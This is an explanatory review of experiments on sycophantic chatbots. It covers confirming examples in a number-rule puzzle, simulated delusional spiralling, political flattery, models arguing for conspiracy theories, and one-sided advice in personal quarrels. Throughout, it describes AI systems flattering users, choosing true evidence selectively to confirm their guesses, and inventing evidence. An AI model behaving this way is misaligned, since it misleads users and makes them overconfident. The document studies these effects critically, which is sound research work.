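Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people through Prolific, changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even", and had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supply the new triples. In each of three rounds, the participant saw a triple, guessed the rule, and rated how likely the guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Everyone started with 2-4-6, so each participant saw only two triples from the chatbot.

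The researchers compared five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version gave triples that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". The disconfirming version gave triples that fitted the true rule but did not fit the guess, such as 2-8-14. The random version took even-number triples from a prepared list, whatever the participant had guessed. The default version had instructions to run the game but none about how to choose triples. The "agreeable" version had instructions to praise the participant's thinking enthusiastically, but also none about how to choose triples.

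### Why fitting examples raise confidence

Suppose a woman sees 2-4-6 and considers only two rules, "even numbers going up by two" (the narrow rule) and "any three even numbers" (the broad rule). She gives the narrow rule an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that one in ten triples drawn from the broad rule goes up by two.

She states the narrow rule, and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12. A triple that goes up by two is certain under the narrow rule and has a one-in-ten chance under the broad rule, so her odds rise tenfold, to 40 to 1, or about 98%. After 14-16-18 they reach 400 to 1, or 99.8%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has assumed that the chatbot drew the triples from the true rule. It chose them to fit her guess, so she would have seen triples like these whichever rule was true, and her confidence should have stayed at 80%.

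An example d multiplies the odds of a guess h* over a rival h by p(d | h*) / p(d | h), the chance of seeing d if the guess is true divided by its chance if the rival is true. When the examples come from the guess itself, the logarithm of this ratio is positive on average, so the odds keep growing unless both rules predict the same examples. When the examples come from the real world, the odds eventually favour the rule that predicts them best, which is the true rule if the person has thought of it.

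Batista and Griffiths also derive what happens to a group's average belief. They assume that people state guesses in proportion to their beliefs, so if 100 people each give the narrow rule an 80% chance, 80 will state it and 20 will state the broad rule. The chatbot then draws a triple from whichever rule each person stated. All 80 who stated the narrow rule see a triple that goes up by two and become 98% sure of it. Of the 20 who stated the broad rule, two happen to see such a triple and also become 98% sure of the narrow rule. The other 18 see a triple that rules out the narrow rule. Everyone is now more certain, but the average belief in the narrow rule is still 80% (82 people at 80/82 and 18 at zero), so the group is on average no closer to the truth.

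The same cancellation happens with any number of rules. Write p(h) for a person's belief in rule h before the new example, and p(d) for how strongly the person expected to see example d, averaged over all the rules they consider. After the example, the average belief in h across the group is

Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] = p(h),

where the sum runs over all possible examples. The square brackets contain the standard formula for updating a belief, Bayes' rule, which divides by how strongly the person expected the example. The p(d) outside the brackets is how often the chatbot actually gives that example. The two are equal because the chatbot draws its examples from people's own guesses, so it gives them, on average, exactly what they already expected.

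An unbiased chatbot would break this circle. If the broad rule were true, 90 of the 100 people would see a triple in the first round that ruled out the narrow rule, and about 99 would have seen one by the end of the second. The results also depend on the assumption about how people state guesses. If everyone stated the guess they thought most likely, all 100 would become 98% sure of the narrow rule, and a group that favoured the wrong rule would move further from the truth.

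### What the participants did

| Triples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot and the one instructed to confirm had statistically equivalent effects on both outcomes, within margins that the researchers had set at half a standard deviation.

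The comparison behind the fivefold difference was exploratory, not planned beforehand. The planned comparisons of discovery rates gave weaker results. The difference between confirming and disconfirming triples was not significant (p = 0.143). The difference between default and disconfirming triples was just significant (p = 0.043), and only on a test for a difference in the predicted direction. Disconfirming triples may have helped so little because they can suggest another narrow rule. For instance, 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps", whereas a random triple such as 18-4-10 refutes both.

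Praise on its own had no obvious effect. Participants with the agreeable chatbot found the rule 11.8% of the time, twice as often as those with the default version, but with about a hundred people in each group, this gap could be chance. The examples people saw seem to have mattered more in this puzzle than how warmly the chatbot spoke. Ratings of a chatbot's tone could therefore miss the kind of sycophancy that causes harm.

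### How much certainty did the chatbot create?

The gap in confidence between the confirming and random groups is about 66 points. Only about a seventh of it comes from confidence rising, and the rest comes from people losing confidence after seeing triples that contradicted their guesses, which is a sensible reaction. Confidence rose slightly with the default chatbot, by 0.24 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.43). No group did the puzzle without a chatbot, so part of this rise may have come from growing used to the task.

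Whether the small rise or the large gap is the better measure of harm depends on what the user would otherwise have done. If a man would have spent the evening thinking about his theory alone, the chatbot has done no more than raise his confidence by a few points. If he would have tried the theory on varied cases that could have refuted it, the chatbot has also kept him from being corrected. The puzzle gives estimates of both the rise and the gap, but it cannot show which of these two situations applies to ordinary chatbot users.

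The confidence measure also compares ratings from different rounds, though a participant's guess may have changed between them. Someone who was 85% sure of "goes up by two" in the first round and 60% sure of "even numbers" in the third has found the rule, but their confidence score falls by 25 points. A cleaner measure would ask everyone to rate the same few rules in every round, including the true one. Batista and Griffiths partly address this by separately analyzing participants who never found the rule. Among them, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. Since they all ended with a wrong answer, those who became more confident were more overconfident.

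Missing data are a further concern, because 16.1% of the participants who saw random triples gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. The people who left may have been the most baffled, but their absence can't explain the gap between the two groups' average changes. Even if everyone missing from the random group had gained the full 100 points and everyone missing from the confirming group had lost 100, the random group's average would still have fallen by about 32 points and the confirming group's would have risen by about 7. The discovery result is also fairly safe. If 16% of the random group were missing from that analysis and none of them had found the rule, the discovery rate would drop from 29.5% to about 25%.

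The researchers had planned to drop people with incomplete answers, but instead used a language model to recover the missing answers from their conversations where possible. They also marked the guesses with a different model than planned because it was cheaper. They disclosed both changes, and neither seems likely to have produced differences this large.

The study's short duration is a bigger limitation. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, was paid $1.10, and had no reason to care about the rule afterwards. Nobody checked whether the extra confidence lasted until the next day. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's choice of examples can keep people from discovering that they are wrong, but does not show lasting harm.

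### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

A computer model can run much longer conversations. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The simulated user starts by giving each answer a 50% chance of being true. In each round she states an opinion, which the model picks at random with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then receives two pieces of evidence, which the researchers compare to the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and otherwise points to the false one.

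An impartial chatbot passes on one of the two headlines at random. A sycophantic chatbot gives whatever reply will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and makes up evidence if neither headline serves that purpose. The user assumes throughout that the chatbot is impartial. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran 10,000 conversations at each step. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

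Each headline changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), so she reaches 99% once the misleading headlines outnumber the others by twelve. With an impartial chatbot, the standard formula for a random walk gives this a chance of at most (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users spiralled, and the other half became just as sure of the truth with no better justification. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

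Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user thought. It misled some users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every rate above zero. Sycophancy misleads more users because each misleading reply makes the user more likely to repeat the false opinion, and so to receive another misleading reply.

As a remedy, the researchers then tried stopping the chatbot from making anything up, so a sycophantic reply could only be the more agreeable of two true headlines. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with sycophancy. An impartial chatbot passes on a misleading headline 40% of the time. When the user has stated the false opinion, a sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of the two headlines is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). As long as she keeps stating that opinion,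 the true facts she receives will on balance push her further into it. The confirming chatbot in the number puzzle worked the same way, since all its triples were genuine examples of the rule.

One remedy was to make the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, without telling her how often. She then had to estimate both the answer and the chatbot's reliability. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. The rate declined once 60% or more of replies were sycophantic, because such constant agreement is easy to notice. With both remedies together, spirals still exceeded the baseline when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. An informed user was more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that invented evidence, probably because selective truths leave fewer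 signs of bias.

The pattern is more trustworthy than the percentages, since the researchers chose the settings somewhat arbitrarily. It is also unclear where real chatbots fall on the scale. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier tests with medical and mathematical questions to suggest that 50% to 70% of replies are sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths cite the same tests, but note that the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Agreement that leads a user away from the truth may therefore be much less common than agreement in general.

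The simulated user also has no doctor, newspaper or sceptical relative to consult, which makes her more vulnerable than most people. Someone who ignored everything the chatbot said would never spiral, though they would also learn nothing from it, so she isn't quite the upper limit on human resistance that the paper takes her to be.

### Do users allow for a misleading source?

The woman with the number puzzle and the simulated user both reasoned soundly but ended up with unjustified confidence. A shift in belief may be a rational response to a source the person has good reason to trust, so it does not by itself show that the person's judgement has deteriorated. Researchers also need to measure whether users notice how a chatbot selects what it tells them, and whether they then give its evidence less weight.

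Many users do not seem to notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices worked on problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and attributed differences in the replies to their own prompts or to the task. One participant put a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic chatbot, still believed it after the chatbot disagreed, and rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

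Noticing a chatbot's flattery does not always protect people from it. Chandra and colleagues cite Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose long chatbot conversations *The New York Times* reported in 2025. Both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept talking to it. In other research that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who detected sycophancy became more sceptical, while others considered it acceptable or even welcome.

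The number puzzle could easily include a test of this. After the last round, the researchers could tell participants that the chatbot had chosen its triples to fit their guesses, and then ask for another rating. In the example with two rules, the woman should go from 99.8% back to 80%. If she does, she was misled but can still correct herself. If she stays at 99.8%, she has failed to correct herself despite knowing that her evidence was worthless. A study that stops at the third rating can't distinguish between these two cases.

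Such a test would also need an impartial chatbot for comparison, because a user who has learned to distrust all chatbots will resist a sycophantic one but will also reject good evidence. The test should measure whether she gives less weight to the sycophantic chatbot than to the impartial one.

### Three forms of overconfidence, and metacognitive sensitivity

Studies of chatbots use the word "overconfidence" for several different things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, distinguish three:

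- Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did, for example believing that you got 17 questions right when you got 13.
- Overplacement is wrongly thinking that you did better than other people.
- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is correct.

Overconfidence about one's score and overconfidence about one's rank can move in opposite directions. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they tend to do the reverse. A chatbot that makes a task easier could therefore change both measures without changing how people judge themselves in general.

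The ratings in the number puzzle are relevant to overprecision, one form of overconfidence, because each participant judged how likely a single guess was to be right. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found that people who looked overprecise on one measure often did not on another, and that overconfidence depended more consistently on the situation than on the person. A study of chatbots should therefore use the same measure and similar questions before and after the conversation, and should not assume that someone who has become too sure about a number rule has become too sure about everything.

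Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

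Sensitivity is different from calibration. Ana, who gave 70% confidence to all ten claims and got seven right, was perfectly calibrated but had an AUC of 0.5, because she was equally confident in the right and wrong claims. Another person might be 20 points too confident about everything and still have an AUC near 1, so they would know which answers to check first. For a chatbot user, this ability may matter more than having the right average confidence, because it determines whether they double-check the dubious legal citation or the sound one.

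### Confidence when a chatbot helps

Several experiments apply these measures to people who solve problems with an AI. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. In the first, 246 people used ChatGPT to help them answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. They also estimated, on average, that they had done better than 69% of the other participants, when accurate estimates would have averaged about 50%. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

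The second study added a comparison group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment.

| | Without AI (207 people) | With AI (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Own estimate | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (AUC) | 0.61 | 0.62 |

ChatGPT improved people's scores, and their estimates of those scores rose by almost the same amount. This comparison does not support the title of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, because people overestimated just as much without AI. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. If those ratings are read as percentages, people with AI were about 85% confident and 67% correct, while people without it were about 75% confident and 49% correct. By that measure, the AI users were less overconfident.

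In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found more cause for concern, using a chatbot that was often wrong. They gave people seven problems that tempt them towards a quick but wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which was secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right on problems where it was set to be correct and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time.

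Average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it, a rise of 11.7 points. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so average accuracy rose by only about 5 points and people became more overconfident. But this result depended on the error rate, which Shaw and Nave chose. By their figures, if confidence had still risen by 11.7 points, a chatbot that was right about two-thirds of the time would have raised accuracy by the same amount. A more accurate one would have left people less overconfident than those who worked alone. An experiment like this can measure how readily people follow a chatbot, but it needs a realistic error rate to show whether ordinary use makes them overconfident.

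In other tasks, AI has improved calibration. The novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) were very overconfident with or without a language model. When they reported 100% confidence, those with a model scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%. Those with a model were more confident overall, but their confidence predicted their results better.

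The way a chatbot presents its answers can also affect users' confidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own final answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.25 with the baseline display. It fell to 4.09 when the display showed how uncertain the model was about its answer as a whole, and to 3.96 when it showed uncertainty about particular relations within the answer. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces one at a time, made no significant difference. Under every display, participants were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

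Most of these experiments measure people while the AI is still helping them, but a lasting distortion would have to show up afterwards. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for a lasting effect on accuracy in *Designing Against Deskilling*. In their experiment, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then took a test without it. Access to the assistant did not significantly lower test scores compared with practising without AI. But the assistant gave full solutions only on request, fewer than 40% of those who used its basic form ever asked for one, and the test came immediately after a brief practice session.

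## Political conversations with flattering chatbots

Researchers can't check opinions on gun control against a known answer, as they can with a number puzzle. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how flattering chatbots affect such opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of that view. They then had a short conversation with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave both ratings again. One version of the chatbot was told to validate and affirm the participant's perspective. A "disagreeable" version was told to question that perspective and open the participant up to other views. A third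 version had no instructions, and a fourth, the control, talked about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5, and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people, and varied whether the chatbot gave any facts.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the flattering chatbot made opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control. The paper's abstract reports that disagreeable chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty, although some early press coverage said they had no such effect.

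In the political experiments, GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. But in the number puzzle, an uninstructed chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The political experiments are therefore better evidence of how a chatbot can affect people when told to flatter them than of how ordinary use affects them.

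Participants also compared themselves with the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Those who had talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves higher, a form of overplacement, although a later three-week trial did not find inflated self-ratings. Distortion is easier to identify in these ratings than in the political outcomes, because random assignment makes the groups about equally intelligent to begin with and a short chat about gun control is unlikely to make anyone more intelligent. Higher ratings in one group therefore suggest that its members have come to overrate themselves.

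### Facts and validation

Flattering chatbots usually tell users that they have a point and also give them facts that support it. The third experiment separated the two. Some flattering and some disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or only disagreed. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot ended up more extreme than people who had talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

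This fits the number puzzle, where Batista and Griffiths found that well-chosen examples kept people from the right answer while praise had no obvious effect. It also fits research on deliberate persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and skilled human persuaders, including champion debaters, argue for political positions in text chats. The AI changed people's opinions more than the humans did, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over the best debaters disappeared.

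The comparison between facts and validation is hard to interpret because a gap between flattering and disagreeable chatbots can come from the flattering one raising extremity, the disagreeable one lowering it, or both. If the gap came mostly from the disagreeable chatbot's facts, the experiment would mainly show that good counter-arguments moderate people's views. Comparing each version with the dogs-and-cats control would separate these effects.

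Disagreement may not moderate everyone either. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that people changed their opinions more after talking to an opposing chatbot than to either of two other kinds. But in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a reading of 336 participants' conversations suggested that people with more extreme views may hold to them firmly when a chatbot disagrees. The chatbot's apparent political side also matters. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), conversations reduced partisan hostility when a chatbot posing as an opponent agreed with the participant, or when one posing as an ally disagreed.

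### What extremity leaves out

Attitude extremity is the distance between an opinion and the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 (fully against gun control) to 100 (fully in favour), a woman who answers 70 has an extremity of 20. If a disagreeable chatbot moves her to 55, her extremity falls to 5. If it moves her to 20, her extremity rises to 30, and researchers would record that disagreement had made her more extreme, even though she had changed sides.

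Such reversals are common when a chatbot argues well. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 48% of people who initially opposed the position the AI argued for supported it afterwards. Persuasion researchers avoid the problem by measuring movement towards or away from a stated position. Studies of flattery should report this movement alongside extremity.

The ends of the scale also limit what a study can detect. A flattering chatbot can add at most five points to an opinion that starts at 95, while a disagreeable one can lower it by much more. Results from people who begin near the middle give a fairer comparison.

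Having participants rate their opinions before the chat makes small effects like these much easier to detect, because opinions on gun control differ far more between people than they change during one chat. If the first rating correlates at 0.9 with the second, adjusting for it removes 81% (0.9²) of the variance in the second, and a study needs only about a fifth as many participants as it would without the adjustment.

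### Is greater certainty a distortion?

Someone who becomes more certain about abortion or immigration may have heard good reasons for a vague opinion, so the rise in certainty is not obviously a fault. "Certain" can also mean either sure of what one thinks or sure that it is correct. Talking about almost any subject may help people become sure of what they think about it, but a chat about dogs and cats gives no practice in stating views on guns. A study could ask about the two kinds of certainty separately.

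Even so, we can show without knowing who is right that a chatbot that agrees with everybody makes a group's judgement worse. Suppose 100 people are 70% sure that a factual claim in the gun debate is true, such as that stricter background checks reduce gun deaths, and another 100 are 70% sure it is false. After flattering conversations, all 200 are 74% sure of their own view.

If the claim is true, the first group's average Brier score improves from 0.09 to about 0.07, and the second group's worsens from 0.49 to about 0.55. The overall average worsens from 0.29 to about 0.31. If the claim is false, the two groups' scores are swapped, and the overall average worsens by the same amount. Half of these people are wrong whether the claim is true or false, so any rise in their average confidence increases overconfidence.

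Rathje and colleagues kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even, so their samples resembled this example. The argument supports their use of the word "overconfidence" to the extent that participants' certainty was about facts. It doesn't apply to the part of the gun debate that concerns values, such as how much liberty to give up for safety, where there may be no correct answer. It also doesn't show which individuals' judgement got worse, since half of the participants moved closer to the truth.

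The same arithmetic would also make a disagreeable chatbot look good. In an evenly divided group, anything that pushes everyone towards 50% improves the average score, including statistics the chatbot invented, so lower certainty doesn't prove better reasoning.

Researchers can get firmer evidence by asking political questions that have factual answers. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people estimated what supporters of the other party thought about environmental policy, and researchers can check such estimates against those supporters' actual views. Participants then spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about the topic while it played a typical supporter of that party. Their estimates became more accurate, by 0.71 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans. A study of flattery could use similar questions to test whether people who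 become more certain also become better informed.

Rathje and colleagues' experiments include another question with a known answer, which is whether the chatbot was biased. The researchers had told the flattering chatbot to take the participant's side, yet participants regarded it as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. They also preferred the flattering chatbots and chose to talk to them. Their failure to notice the flattery's bias is probably the clearest sign of poor judgement in the three experiments, since people cannot allow for a bias they have not noticed.

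### From certainty to strength

Persuasion researchers distinguish an extreme attitude from a strong one. A strong attitude lasts, resists counter-arguments, and affects what the person thinks and does. People are often certain of their strong attitudes, but someone can also be very sure of an opinion they formed ten minutes ago and drop it at the first objection. Resistance to counter-arguments is the most important feature for a study of belief distortion because it is closely related to self-correction.

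To measure it, researchers could give everyone the same strong counter-argument after the conversation and compare how much each group's views change. The counter-argument would need to suit both sides of the issue. Otherwise, participants who held the better-supported view would look stubborn when they had good reason not to change their minds. The results would again be easier to interpret if the question were factual.

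Attitude ratings are also a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But across models and persuasion strategies, effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. A flattering chatbot could therefore make someone more likely to act while leaving their stated certainty almost unchanged, or change their stated certainty without making them more likely to act.

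### Guessing the hypothesis

If a participant rates her certainty about gun control before and after talking to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with her, she may guess what the researchers expect. If she wants to be helpful, she may give the answer she thinks they want. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and asking the same questions before and after the conversation makes it more likely.

Several findings suggest that participants' eagerness to please is not the main explanation. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, participants could have guessed the purpose just as easily whether or not the chatbot gave facts, so eagerness to please should have produced a difference in extremity in both cases. Extremity differed only when the chatbot gave facts.

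In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that said the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The disclosure reduced persuasion. This suggests that participants were not simply changing their answers to cooperate with the researchers, since they would then presumably have moved further once they knew which way the chatbot was instructed to push them. The evidence is indirect because a participant may resist a chatbot while still wanting to help the researchers.

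Researchers can also check whether participants' guesses about the hypothesis affect their ratings. They can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, or tell a random half that the researchers expect certainty to fall. If the two halves give similar ratings, these guesses probably matter little. A follow-up survey weeks later, presented as a separate study, makes it harder for participants to remember which answer would please the researchers.

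### How long the changes last

Most of a single conversation's effect on a political opinion seems to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to models that argued for a policy position. One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions once more. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers argue that careless answers or a wish to please can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is convincing for the remaining 1.9 points, but some of the 11 points that disappeared could have come from politeness rather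 than a change of opinion that later faded.

If the 4.04-point rise in certainty faded at the same rate, about a point and a half would be left after a month and half a point after most of a year. The rate may well be different, because people go back to friends and news sources that favour their old opinion, which would work against a changed opinion but may further strengthen a reinforced one. The estimate is also for a single conversation, so it doesn't apply to someone who uses a flattering chatbot every day.

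In one small study, the effect did not fade. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared moral judgements after a chatbot tried to change them with judgements after a neutral chat. On an index of movement in the intended direction, the two conditions differed by 0.107 immediately afterwards and by 0.128 two weeks later. But only about 50 people took part, and the later difference was barely significant after the researchers removed two outliers, so the result justifies little more than repeating the study with more people.

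### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best-known evidence that chatbots can improve beliefs comes from experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against their particular reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months, even though many psychologists had thought such beliefs almost immune to evidence.

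The same method works in the other direction. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false, so these experiments, unlike those on gun control, can show whether beliefs became less accurate.

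| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These figures are simple before-and-after changes. The researchers left out a control group because earlier studies had found almost no change among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated. When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2, the remaining model, argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

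On average, chatbots arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage, though they did seem to cause more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

People were poor at noticing they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the two chatbots about equally unbiased and thought the one promoting the theory had better arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

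Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But accurate claims could still mislead, as they did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker might find little to correct, arguing for a theory raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

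### Can the misled be corrected?

After the chatbot argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after talking to the first chatbot, and 10% sure after the correction.

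Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the harm, which is true relative to people's starting point. But people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point, about six points less convinced than those who were first misled and then corrected. This difference may reflect the second chatbot's narrower task rather than a lasting effect of the false claims, because it answered the specific falsehoods instead of arguing against the whole theory. A fairer test would give the same correction to people whom no chatbot had misled.

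The conditions for correction were also unusually favourable. The correction came within minutes and began by telling people that they had been deceived. Someone who has spent an evening with a flattering chatbot isn't told this. The participants had also started out undecided, so they had little attachment to the theory. The results show that a false belief produced by a chatbot can be easy to correct when it is new, but not what happens after a chatbot has agreed with someone for weeks.

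Changes in private belief only partly carried over to what people were willing to post in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it increased that share by less than nine points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues see this as further evidence against demand effects, since participants eager to please would have changed their posts as well. But a person might humour a researcher on a private rating scale and still avoid looking foolish in public, so this evidence is not decisive.

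In all four experiments, the views of people who trusted AI more were easier to shift in either direction, while those of frequent AI users were harder to shift. Hours of use would therefore be a poor measure of susceptibility.

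## Advice about personal conflicts

People often ask a chatbot who was right in a quarrel, and the chatbot is given only one side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this kind of advice with 2,405 Americans. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their predictions and planned analyses beforehand.

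In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one story, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas in the home of his sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The forum had judged the person in each story to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either an approving reply or one that agreed with the forum.

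In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds. To take part, they had to recall something "very similar" to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues with the same title includes the chatbots' instructions. One version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite. Both had to stay polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

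Afterwards, participants rated how right their own behaviour was from 1 to 7. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologize, try to put things right, and change something about themselves to prevent a repeat. The table gives approximate averages, calculated from the differences and percentages that Cheng and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Felt in the right: critical reply | Felt in the right: flattering reply | Repair: critical reply | Repair: flattering reply |
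|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Imagined dispute, source label varied (801) | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

For real conflicts, the flattering chatbot raised people's ratings of their own rightness by 1.03 points (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) and lowered the repair rating by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75). Judging by the widths of these intervals, the standardised effects were roughly 0.6 and 0.25. The flattered groups rated their own rightness similarly in all three experiments, while the criticized groups' ratings varied more. People seem to have resisted criticism better when the quarrel was their own, perhaps because they knew more about it than they could learn about a quarrel from a one-paragraph description.

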